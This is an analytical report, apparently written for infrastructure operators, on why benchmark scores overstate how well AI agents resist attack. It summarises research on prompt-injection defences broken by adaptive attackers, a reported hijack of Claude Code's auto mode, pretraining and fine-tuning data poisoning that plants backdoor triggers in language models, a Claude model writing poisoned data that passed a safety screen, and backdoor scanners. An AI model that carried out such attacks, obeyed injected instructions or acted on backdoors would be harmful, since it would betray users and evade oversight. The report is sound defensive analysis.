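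CAISI's other result, the rise from 57% to 80% when testers tried each attack 25 times, is an average over five injected tasks of very different severity. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to download and run a hostile program. That attack succeeded often and would let an attacker do almost anything on the user's computer. A third, stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom, would do great damage even at a low success rate. A utility likewise couldn't judge its risk from a single rate that covered both ordering the wrong part and stopping a pump.

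### An average attack and the best attack

Let $s(a)$ be the probability that attack $a$ works against a given agent. A static test with a set of attacks $A$ estimates the average, while an attacker who can experiment gets closer to the maximum:

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}s(a)\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}s(a)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is every attack the attacker has the time and skill to find, including those nobody had thought of when the testers chose $A$. Developers can reduce the average over $A$ to zero without changing the maximum over $\mathcal{A}$.

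Suppose testers send the water utility's agent 1,000 differently worded emails, and ten always work while the rest never do. The attack success rate is 1%. An attacker who finds one of those ten can mislead the agent every time, and can send the same email to every other utility that bought the agent. A 1% rate could also mean that each email works one time in a hundred, which is a much smaller problem, and the score alone doesn't show which is true.

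### Twelve defences against attackers who adapted

The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They tested 12 recent defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its restrictions. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers followed each defence's original test procedure, sometimes with additional benchmarks, but replaced the attacks. Their automated attackers proposed a text, observed the defended model's response, and revised the text accordingly. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

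| Defence | Aimed at | Approach | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Injection | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Injection | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Jailbreaks | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Injection | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
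| MetaSecAlign | Injection | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Both | A separate detector screens text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Both | A separate detector screens text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Injection | Uses a hidden check | Every case tested |
| MELON | Injection | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

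On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the first two defences had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

Nasr and colleagues think such defences fail because their designers build them around known attacks and hope the protection will extend to others. Real attackers have every reason to look for attacks the designers didn't know about. Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked like routine office policy, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also have blocked many legitimate messages.

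The attackers in these experiments had a great deal of computing power, and some could see how confident a detector was in each judgement. A stranger emailing a waterworks would lack these advantages. Nasr and colleagues defend this as normal practice in security research, where testers assume that the attacker knows the design. They add that a defence isn't really hard to break if it falls to a day's work on a cluster of ordinary graphics chips. Their approach is fair for testing a defence, but an operator also cares what an attack costs, because many criminals will move on to an easier victim. The researchers still see some value in detectors, which stop unsophisticated attacks cheaply.

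They also acknowledge that when their own method fails to break a defence, this doesn't prove the defence is sound.

### Public benchmarks that a simple filter can beat

A benchmark is saturated when so many systems get nearly perfect scores that it no longer separates them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reached such scores with a simple filter, a second language model that rewrote everything an agent's tools returned and left out anything that looked like a planted instruction. With GPT-4o as the agent, the filter cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 58% to zero, while the completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 83% to 74%. With the filter, the attack success rate was also zero on a second benchmark and 0.3% or less on a third.

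On a fourth benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 16% of attacks still succeeded, but the researchers attributed this largely to the scoring. The benchmark adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent didn't choose them, and counts any use of those tools as a successful attack. When the researchers let an undefended agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 74% to 9%. Faulty tests can therefore make agents look either more or less vulnerable than they are.

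Bhagwatkar and colleagues then attacked their own filter on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to stronger methods only when the weaker ones failed. The standard attacks never worked. More plausible deceptions succeeded 12.5% of the time, and an automated attacker that adapted to the filter raised the success rate to 30%. They ran the same sequence of attacks against a rival defence, PromptArmor, and the success rate reached 75.5%, although its developers had reported 0.47% on AgentDojo. The two defences had scored almost the same on the standard benchmark, but PromptArmor was much weaker against the stronger attacks. Because the team designed both the filter and the attacks, an attacker with no stake in the filter might exceed 30%.

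### A public contest with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a three-week contest in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 leading models. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with government AI institutes and several of the models' developers.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools, edited software, or operated a computer through its screen. Four served as a trial, and most of the results concern the other 37. The participant controlled one piece of outside data, such as an email or a web page, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide the action. In one, the agent was checking for urgent mail, and the participant had to get it to mark a message about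 a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Concealment would also matter in a control room, because the operator on duty sees the agent's summary and is unlikely to read a full log of its actions.

Participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced these models.

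The contest's rates are much lower than those of Nasr and colleagues, but they aren't directly comparable because the two studies counted different things. The contest's rate divides successes by all attempts, including every draft that a participant tried and dropped. Counted by scenario, participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 (35%) and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Successful attacks often worked again. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of them on all the models. The Claude and GPT models had some of the lowest original attack success rates in the contest, but at least half of the attacks that had worked on one of these models worked on it again. Attacks that worked on stronger models often worked on weaker ones too. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5.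 One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models. If many utilities buy agents built on the same few models, an attacker could develop one attack and use it on all of them.

Attackers in the contest had some advantages. They could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single exchange with the agent. They also warn against reading the absolute figures as a measure of a deployed system's security. But an attack usually counted as failed if the agent took the harmful action and mentioned it afterwards. The harmful action itself occurred in 1% to 3% of judged attacks on the most resistant models.

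Automated attackers have also improved since then. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, people succeeded in every case in a selected set, while the search program succeeded in 69%. OpenAI later trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models and ran it on a copy of the contest's scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human participants. GPT-5.1's record in the contest evidently reflected the limits of its attackers more than its own resistance to attack.

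### How a small rate grows over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The lowest attack success rate in the contest was 0.5%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a $1-0.995^{200}\approx 63\%$ chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker could send a utility that many emails over a few months without them standing out from its usual email.

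| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 59% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.21% | 2% | 34% | 88% |

Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance that at least one succeeds can be higher or lower than this calculation gives. Some attacks have almost no chance in a given situation, however often the attacker repeats them. Suppose the 0.5% is an average over two equally common kinds of task, one where attacks succeed 1% of the time and another where they never do. Then 200 attempts would produce at least one success in 87% of tasks of the first kind and none of the second, for an average of 43% instead of 63%. CAISI's figures show the same effect. If each attempt had a 57% chance on every task, 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded on all of them, but the average only reached 80%.

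An attacker who learns from each failure succeeds more often than the formula predicts. The model's interface can also make a large difference. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 recorded no successes in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had got through by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% still got through by the 200th attempt. Many control rooms run on graphical displays, so a utility whose agent will operate them shouldn't rely on the coding result.

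### Attacks on agents that manage networks

Most prompt injection tests use office work or shopping. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents for network operations, the job of keeping an organisation's routers, firewalls and connections running. In each of 130 scenarios, an agent received a task and a piece of operational text, such as an incident ticket or a log, and chose one action. Safe choices included fetching more logs or opening a ticket. The main danger was that the agent would change the network's configuration without approval.

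Of the 130 scenarios, 40 were harmless, 40 contained crude attacks that told the agent to ignore the rules, and 40 contained more plausible text, including false claims that a manager had approved a change. In the last ten, the change was genuinely approved and the agent was supposed to make it. Across three small models, agents without a defence took an unsafe action in 82.5% of the attacks.

| Defence | Unsafe actions, crude attacks | Unsafe actions, plausible attacks |
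|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% |
| Safety instructions | 13.5% | 37.8% |
| Safety instructions, with a reminder after the text | 10.8% | 32.5% |
| Spotlighting | 8.3% | 28.3% |
| The same model checks the proposed action | 5% | 15% |
| Software blocks every configuration change | 5% | 5% |
| Software checks the change against approval records | 0% | 0% |

The three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so current models would probably resist more of the attacks. The differences between defences are more informative. With spotlighting, one model still took unsafe actions 48.8% of the time and another only 1.3%, so the defence's effect in one product is a poor guide to its effect in another. Blocking every configuration change stopped most attacks, but it also stopped all the approved changes, which would make the agent useless for that part of the job.

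The last defence is a short program outside the model. It allows a configuration change only if a separate, trusted record confirms the approval, the device, the exact change and the time window. None of the 240 attacks led to an unsafe action, and every approved change went through. This result follows from the design, because a false claim in a ticket can't alter the approval record. It would not hold if an attacker got into the record, which Shayoni and colleagues assume cannot happen. They also tested only one action at a time, with attacks fixed in advance.

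A zero that comes from sampling a model's behaviour is weaker evidence. If $n$ independent trials produce no successes, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the true attack success rate were above about 1.2%, 240 independent trials would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. Shayoni and colleagues use a slightly different method and get an upper bound of 1.58%. But their 240 trials were 80 scenarios run on each of three models, so they may not be independent. With 80 independent trials, the first method would give a bound of 3.7%.

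These bounds fall slowly as the number of tests grows. Suppose the water utility expects 1,000 attempts a year and wants less than a 5% chance that any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the success rate per attempt must be below about 1 in 19,500. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would need roughly 58,000 independent attacks without a single success, all drawn from the kinds of attack the utility will face. Nobody knows how to draw such a sample, because it would have to represent attacks that haven't been written yet.

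### The zero score of Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on the user's computer. It used to ask the user to approve many of them. In auto mode, a classifier instead checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change in August and reported results from an evaluation the company had commissioned from Trajectory Labs.

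The evaluators used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and none succeeded against two other Claude models. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with a similar automatic reviewer.

The evaluation ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, but repeated runs of one scenario are not independent attacks. The upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent, and about 4% if the runs of a scenario always came out the same way, which would leave only 72 trials. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the sample. The attack designers had optimised these against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the evaluation shows how Opus 5 handled attacks that were new to it but not tailored to it.

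Less than three weeks after the announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. A user asked the agent to summarise a web page, and the attacker's program ended up running on the user's computer. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Rehberger tried three variants five times each. Two worked three times and the third worked four times. The true rate is very uncertain with so few runs, and for three successes in five, a standard 95% interval runs from about 15% to 95%. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes Rehberger describing the results as "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

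Both results can be correct because the score reflects only the attacks sampled in the evaluation, and Rehberger wrote a different one.

It isn't clear that this was prompt injection in the strict sense. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the programmer Willison (2026) first treated it as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed hostile instructions from the website. The attacker had set up the agent's surroundings so that ordinary steps led to harm. On that view, the zero for prompt injection is still correct and the evaluation didn't cover this type of attack, but a utility attacked this way would still have a stranger's program running on its computer.

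Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company called auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Rehberger concludes that the real boundary is isolation, which means running the agent where it can't reach anything valuable. Crosley, too, takes Anthropic's reply to mean that developers have been relying on the wrong layer.

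Anthropic had said in its announcement that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and it advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. But a study in the same announcement gives reason to doubt how well that will work. Of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% stopped an obviously dangerous command when a request to approve it appeared among routine ones, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests stopped the dangerous command about 5% of the time. The testers weren't working on their own systems and may have been less careful than a plant operator would be, but asking a person to click "approve" is evidently a weak safeguard.

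The AI Now Institute got both companies' coding agents to run hostile code during a security review. It warns against rushing defensive AI into safety-critical infrastructure, citing initiatives such as Executive Order 14409.

### Has resistance improved?

Resistance to prompt injection has improved a great deal, by most measures. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but now succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this next-generation model withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, which means about one-eighteenth as many attacks succeeded. OpenAI also dropped two older injection tests from the card because recent models had saturated them.

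OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train and to test its models, so part of this gain may be resistance specific to the attacks GPT-Red tends to produce. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages describe results in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach. Still, GPT-Red searches for attacks instead of replaying a fixed list, so a low attack success rate against it is much better evidence than a low rate on AgentDojo's standard attacks.

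Anthropic's models have improved too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test that allows 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In 129 browser-agent scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without auto mode's protections and never with them.

Comparisons between models have held up better than absolute rates. The weakest model in Gray Swan's contest failed 17 times as often as the strongest, and the order stayed broadly the same when Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks on every model. An exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the weakest by a wide margin in the contest but much closer to the others in the rerun. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such comparisons can help users choose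 a model for an agent. They provide information that a capability benchmark doesn't, because capability and resistance were only weakly related in the contest. The correlation between a model's score on a science test and its attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models.

A buyer can make such comparisons only when the models faced the same attacks under the same rules, which is rarely true of two companies' system cards. GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% looks ten times better than Opus 5's 2.0%, but the 0.21% is a rate per attempt, while the 2.0% is a rate after 15 attempts. Fifteen independent attempts at 0.21% would give about 3.1%, which is worse than 2.0%. This conversion still doesn't show which model is safer, because the attacks were different.

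## Can a benchmark reveal that a model has been poisoned?

Prompt injection reaches the water utility's agent through the messages it reads at work. An attacker can also reach the agent earlier, by poisoning the data its model learns from. Data poisoning is usually meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be an odd string of characters, a name, a topic or a style of writing.

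### Why the score stays the same

Each training example slightly changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, making the model more likely to give the answers in the data. Suppose someone adds records to the utility's maintenance history in which every alarm that mentions a certain valve code is diagnosed as "sensor fault, no action needed". A model trained on that history will learn this pattern like any other. It will still learn to diagnose everything else from the genuine records, so it can still get 940 of the vendor's 1,000 stored alarms right, provided none of them mentions that code.

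A test can expose the backdoor only if one of its items contains the trigger, and the chance of that grows with the number of items. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary input in a million, a test of 10,000 independently drawn inputs has about a 1% chance of containing it. Testers would need roughly 3 million items for a 95% chance. Rerunning the same test doesn't help, because the items are the same. Even if the trigger did appear once in 10,000 items, the wrong answer would lower the score by a hundredth of a percentage point and look like any other mistake. An attacker can supply the trigger deliberately instead of waiting for it to occur by chance.

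### How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict text from an enormous collection, most of it from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text to poison a model. That would make larger models harder to attack, since they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Of these, 36 got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. The other 36, all of the two smaller sizes, got half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text to make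 it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

The researchers also trained Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They compared the modified model with the original on eight standard benchmarks.

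| Benchmark | Original model | Model with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 32.9% | 32.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 68.5% | 68.7% |
| LAMBADA | 68.8% | 69.1% |
| LogiQA | 23.0% | 22.0% |
| PIQA | 75.8% | 75.6% |
| SciQ | 91.1% | 91.7% |
| WinoGrande | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| HellaSwag | 49.6% | 49.7% |

The backdoored model did better on four benchmarks, worse on three and the same on one.

A benchmark can favour the poisoned model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The poisoned model complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused them all when it was absent. On 100 easy science questions, the original model scored 95%, the poisoned version 75%, and a version fine-tuned without any poison 50%. A buyer choosing between the two fine-tuned versions by score would have picked the one with the backdoor.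 The researchers suspect that the poisoned version benefited from more varied training data.

These results leave questions open. Thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards, and gibberish is a simple behaviour that any operator would notice. Developers also train a pretrained model further to turn it into an assistant or agent, which may remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. But that training directly opposed the hidden behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what that behaviour is can't target it.

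### A backdoor that makes an agent act

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and followed it through later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then trained each one on only clean data to become an agent that operates a command line. The hidden behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. In one version, the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name.

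In 32 attempts per prompt, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of the prompts containing such a path, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent. Larger models were more vulnerable, at least in this range. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

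Other versions of the attack were much weaker. When the trigger was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task, the largest agent issued the command on 10.5% of prompts. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate was 1.4%. The main experiments used the equivalent of about 500,000. The figure of 250 documents may therefore not apply to harmful actions by agents. Neither team tested models close to the size of the leading commercial ones.

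Paths containing a company's name are rare in public benchmarks but routine on that company's own computers, so a trial there that logs every command could well set off a backdoor with the file-path trigger before the agent goes into service. The trial would still miss any trigger that doesn't occur naturally at the site.

### Can developers screen out the poison?

Developers screen training data for harmful content, often with another language model. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues instructed a Claude model to write training data that would pass such a screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers don't want. Claude could practise against the screen, which resembled those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour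 in fiction and role-play.

The game deliberately favoured the attacker. A real attacker may not be able to practise against a developer's screen, and Anthropic has other defences besides the screen. But the result matches what happened with prompt injection, where defences that stopped known attacks failed against attackers who could adapt to them.

Removing suspect examples can also have less effect than expected. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that a version of Google's Gemini picked up in fine-tuning, such as confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the confusion, while dropping the same prompts from the data did not. Nobody planted these traits, so the result isn't evidence about poisoning attacks, but a developer cleaning up after one might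 have the same trouble.

Training examples that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written these lists in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, written without the German instruction for users with other names or none. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

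Their explanation is that, in the poisoned examples, the name and the task always occur together. Training then ties the German mostly to the task of listing numbers, which doesn't come up in conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the name or the hidden German influence, so the name becomes the better predictor. Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

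$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L\approx0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

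The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed an AI gaming the grading of its work when given an unusual instruction. Training on these examples alone produced misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, while training on a mixture that was 80% clean produced them 15.7% of the time. The study's language models were all small, and the researchers built the poisoned datasets for the study. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that the amount of clean data made little difference, so clean data evidently doesn't strengthen every poison.

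A utility that trains a model on a mix of purchased fault records and its own logs has a reason to test that model, because the purchased records might produce no odd behaviour until the utility adds those logs.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors will escape any practical amount of testing. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds that its accuracy is fine. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

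Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier that answers $1$ or $-1$, and $\tilde h$ the version with the backdoor. The key turns any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ for which

$$\tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x)$$

The first theorem concerns a tester who can query both models as often as is practical but can't look inside them. Without the key, the tester has a negligible chance of finding even one input on which $h$ and $\tilde h$ differ. The proof relies on digital signatures, which people use to prove who sent a message. Finding an input that activates the backdoor would amount to forging a signature, so the theorem holds as long as the signature scheme is secure. Benchmarks consist of queries, so the theorem applies to every benchmark short enough to run.

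The second theorem is stronger but covers only two kinds of model, both far simpler than the language models in today's agents. Even a tester with all the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell whether one of these models has a backdoor. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure starts from. The proof assumes that certain problems, some of them about high-dimensional grids called lattices, are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

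In both theorems, the attacker trains the model. An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors that enter training solely through the labels of poisoned examples. A defender who has the weights, and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, can reconstruct the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. The attacker's training procedure is a way of learning that rule from examples, so the defender can run it again. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

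However, the defender's examples must include inputs that contain the trigger, and a utility that only suspects its model is poisoned has no such inputs. Kaneko also does not address the task of detecting whether a backdoor exists, which sounds easier.

A buyer who distrusts the vendor could ask for cryptographic proof that the vendor ran an agreed training procedure, using random numbers the buyer supplied. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this remedy and note that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The remedy is also better suited to a vendor that only rents out computing power than to one hired for its expertise.

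### How well do scanners work?

Most attackers will probably use something simpler than these constructions, and scanners can find many simple backdoors. One of the best results comes from Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack, which needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

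If those rates held for the models a utility might download, a clean scan would cut the odds of such a backdoor by a factor of about eight. For example, if 1% of the models on offer were poisoned, about 0.12% of those that passed the scan would be. The false-alarm rate is less certain, because no false alarms in 13 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%.

The scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context. It samples text from the suspect model to try to recover poisoned training data the model has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this sampling step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about a fictional world. Only one of the 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor.

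*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that searches for backdoor triggers without running the model. It compares numbers in the weights and selects the most suspicious token in the vocabulary. The method found part of the true trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models. When Khilar trained models specifically to defeat it, the selection rule failed, although the weights still held traces of the trigger. A high score on a fixed set of backdoors, like one on a fixed set of prompt injections, therefore may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the defense.

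Other researchers inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used this method to separate prompts containing a trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but its researchers already knew the triggers. Complex triggers can be harder to detect. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), two standard detectors did well on a simple trigger but scored close to random guessing on a complex one. The paper's own method was nearly perfect on both once the model had learned the backdoor well.

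Detectors of this kind raise an alarm when a trigger arrives, so they are more useful for monitoring a model in operation than for inspecting it before purchase. Like intrusion detectors, they also face the base-rate problem. Suppose an agent at a bank handles a million inputs a day and an attacker uses the trigger once a year. Even a false-positive rate of 0.001% would produce about 3,650 false alarms for each real one.

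### Data provenance and signed files

A utility can also ask where a model and its data came from, and who could have changed them. Hu and colleagues recommend that developers prefer trusted sources and give less weight to anonymous web text. They are less confident in filtering, because a filter would have to catch nearly all of the poison, which makes up very little of the data and can look ordinary.

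Digital signatures protect the later steps. If a developer signs its weights, the utility can check that the file it downloaded is the one the developer released, which rules out a tampered copy from another website. But a developer whose training data contained poison will sign the poisoned model in good faith. Signed logs have a similar limit. A signature shows which account wrote an entry and that nobody has edited it since, but a dishonest contractor's entry would carry a valid signature too. The logs would still help after an incident, because the utility could remove everything from the suspect account and retrain the model.

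### How exposed is an infrastructure operator?

A backdoor planted in an open-weight model's training data would reach every user of the model, and one triggered by a company's name or a brand of pump controller could target particular victims. An operator that downloads the model may weaken the backdoor by fine-tuning on clean logs, but can't count on that, since the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents survived much more extensive clean training. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions research in which fine-tuning itself triggered the backdoor. Scanning the downloaded file therefore can't replace testing the model after the operator has adapted it.

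Fine-tuning on the operator's own logs gives an attacker a more direct route. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that taught a model to refuse harmful requests produced an attack success rate above 90%. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A maintenance contractor who files two reports a week writes about 100 a year, which is more than the number of poisoned examples in either experiment.

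The attacker would need to control both the description of the fault and the diagnosis the model learns to give. A contractor who writes whole reports controls both, as does anyone who has taken over a technician's account. A stranger who sends emails usually controls only the incoming text. The attacker would also have to know that the utility plans to train on its logs, and wait for it to do so. For most operators, poisoning is probably a less urgent threat than prompt injection, which an outsider can attempt today with a single email.

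The operator can limit the damage without knowing whether its model has a backdoor. Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions the more practical defence, because a hidden command has to run before it can do harm. A program like the one in the network-management tests, which compares each configuration change with a separate approval record, would block an unapproved change whether it came from a planted email or poisoned training data.

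It is hard to tell how often attackers poison models in practice. Researchers made all the backdoored models in these experiments themselves, so the results show what is possible but not how common it is. In 2016, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from them, and the company withdrew it within a day of its launch because it was posting abuse. Tay's abuse was visible to everyone, but a backdoor in a utility's agent would cause no symptoms until someone used the trigger, so a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that operators' models are clean.

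## What does operational resilience require that a benchmark does not test?

A bank that can't rule out a backdoor in its model can still plan for the model to fail. Financial regulators in Britain and the EU require this planning, whatever the cause of the failure. Their rules don't apply to water utilities, but a utility manager could use the same method.

### Rules that start from a failure

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, sets the rules for banks and insurers in Britain. Its *Operational resilience impact tolerances for important business services* (2021) assumes that disruptions will sometimes stop firms from providing their services.

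Each firm first lists its important business services, which are services to outside users whose disruption could endanger the firm or, for some firms, the UK's financial stability. A bank's list might include payments from customers' accounts but not payroll, which serves the bank's own staff. An internal step counts as part of a listed service if the service depends on it. The PRA gives the example of a trade that can't go ahead until the risk management department clears it. If the bank used an AI agent to clear trades, the agent would become part of the service.

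For each service, the firm then sets an impact tolerance, the longest or largest disruption it will accept. The tolerance must include a length of time, and the firm can add other measures, such as the number of payments held up. The firm must set it at the point where any further disruption would put its own safety or financial stability at risk. The tolerance applies even at the busiest times.

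Next, the firm maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that the service needs, including anything that suppliers provide. It then tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios, such as the failure of a major supplier. The tests may be on paper, in a simulation or on live systems. The PRA expects them to focus on response and recovery rather than prevention. Firms had to set their tolerances by 31 March 2022 and be able to stay within them by 31 March 2025. Each firm records its reasoning and its weaknesses in a self-assessment, which the board must approve.

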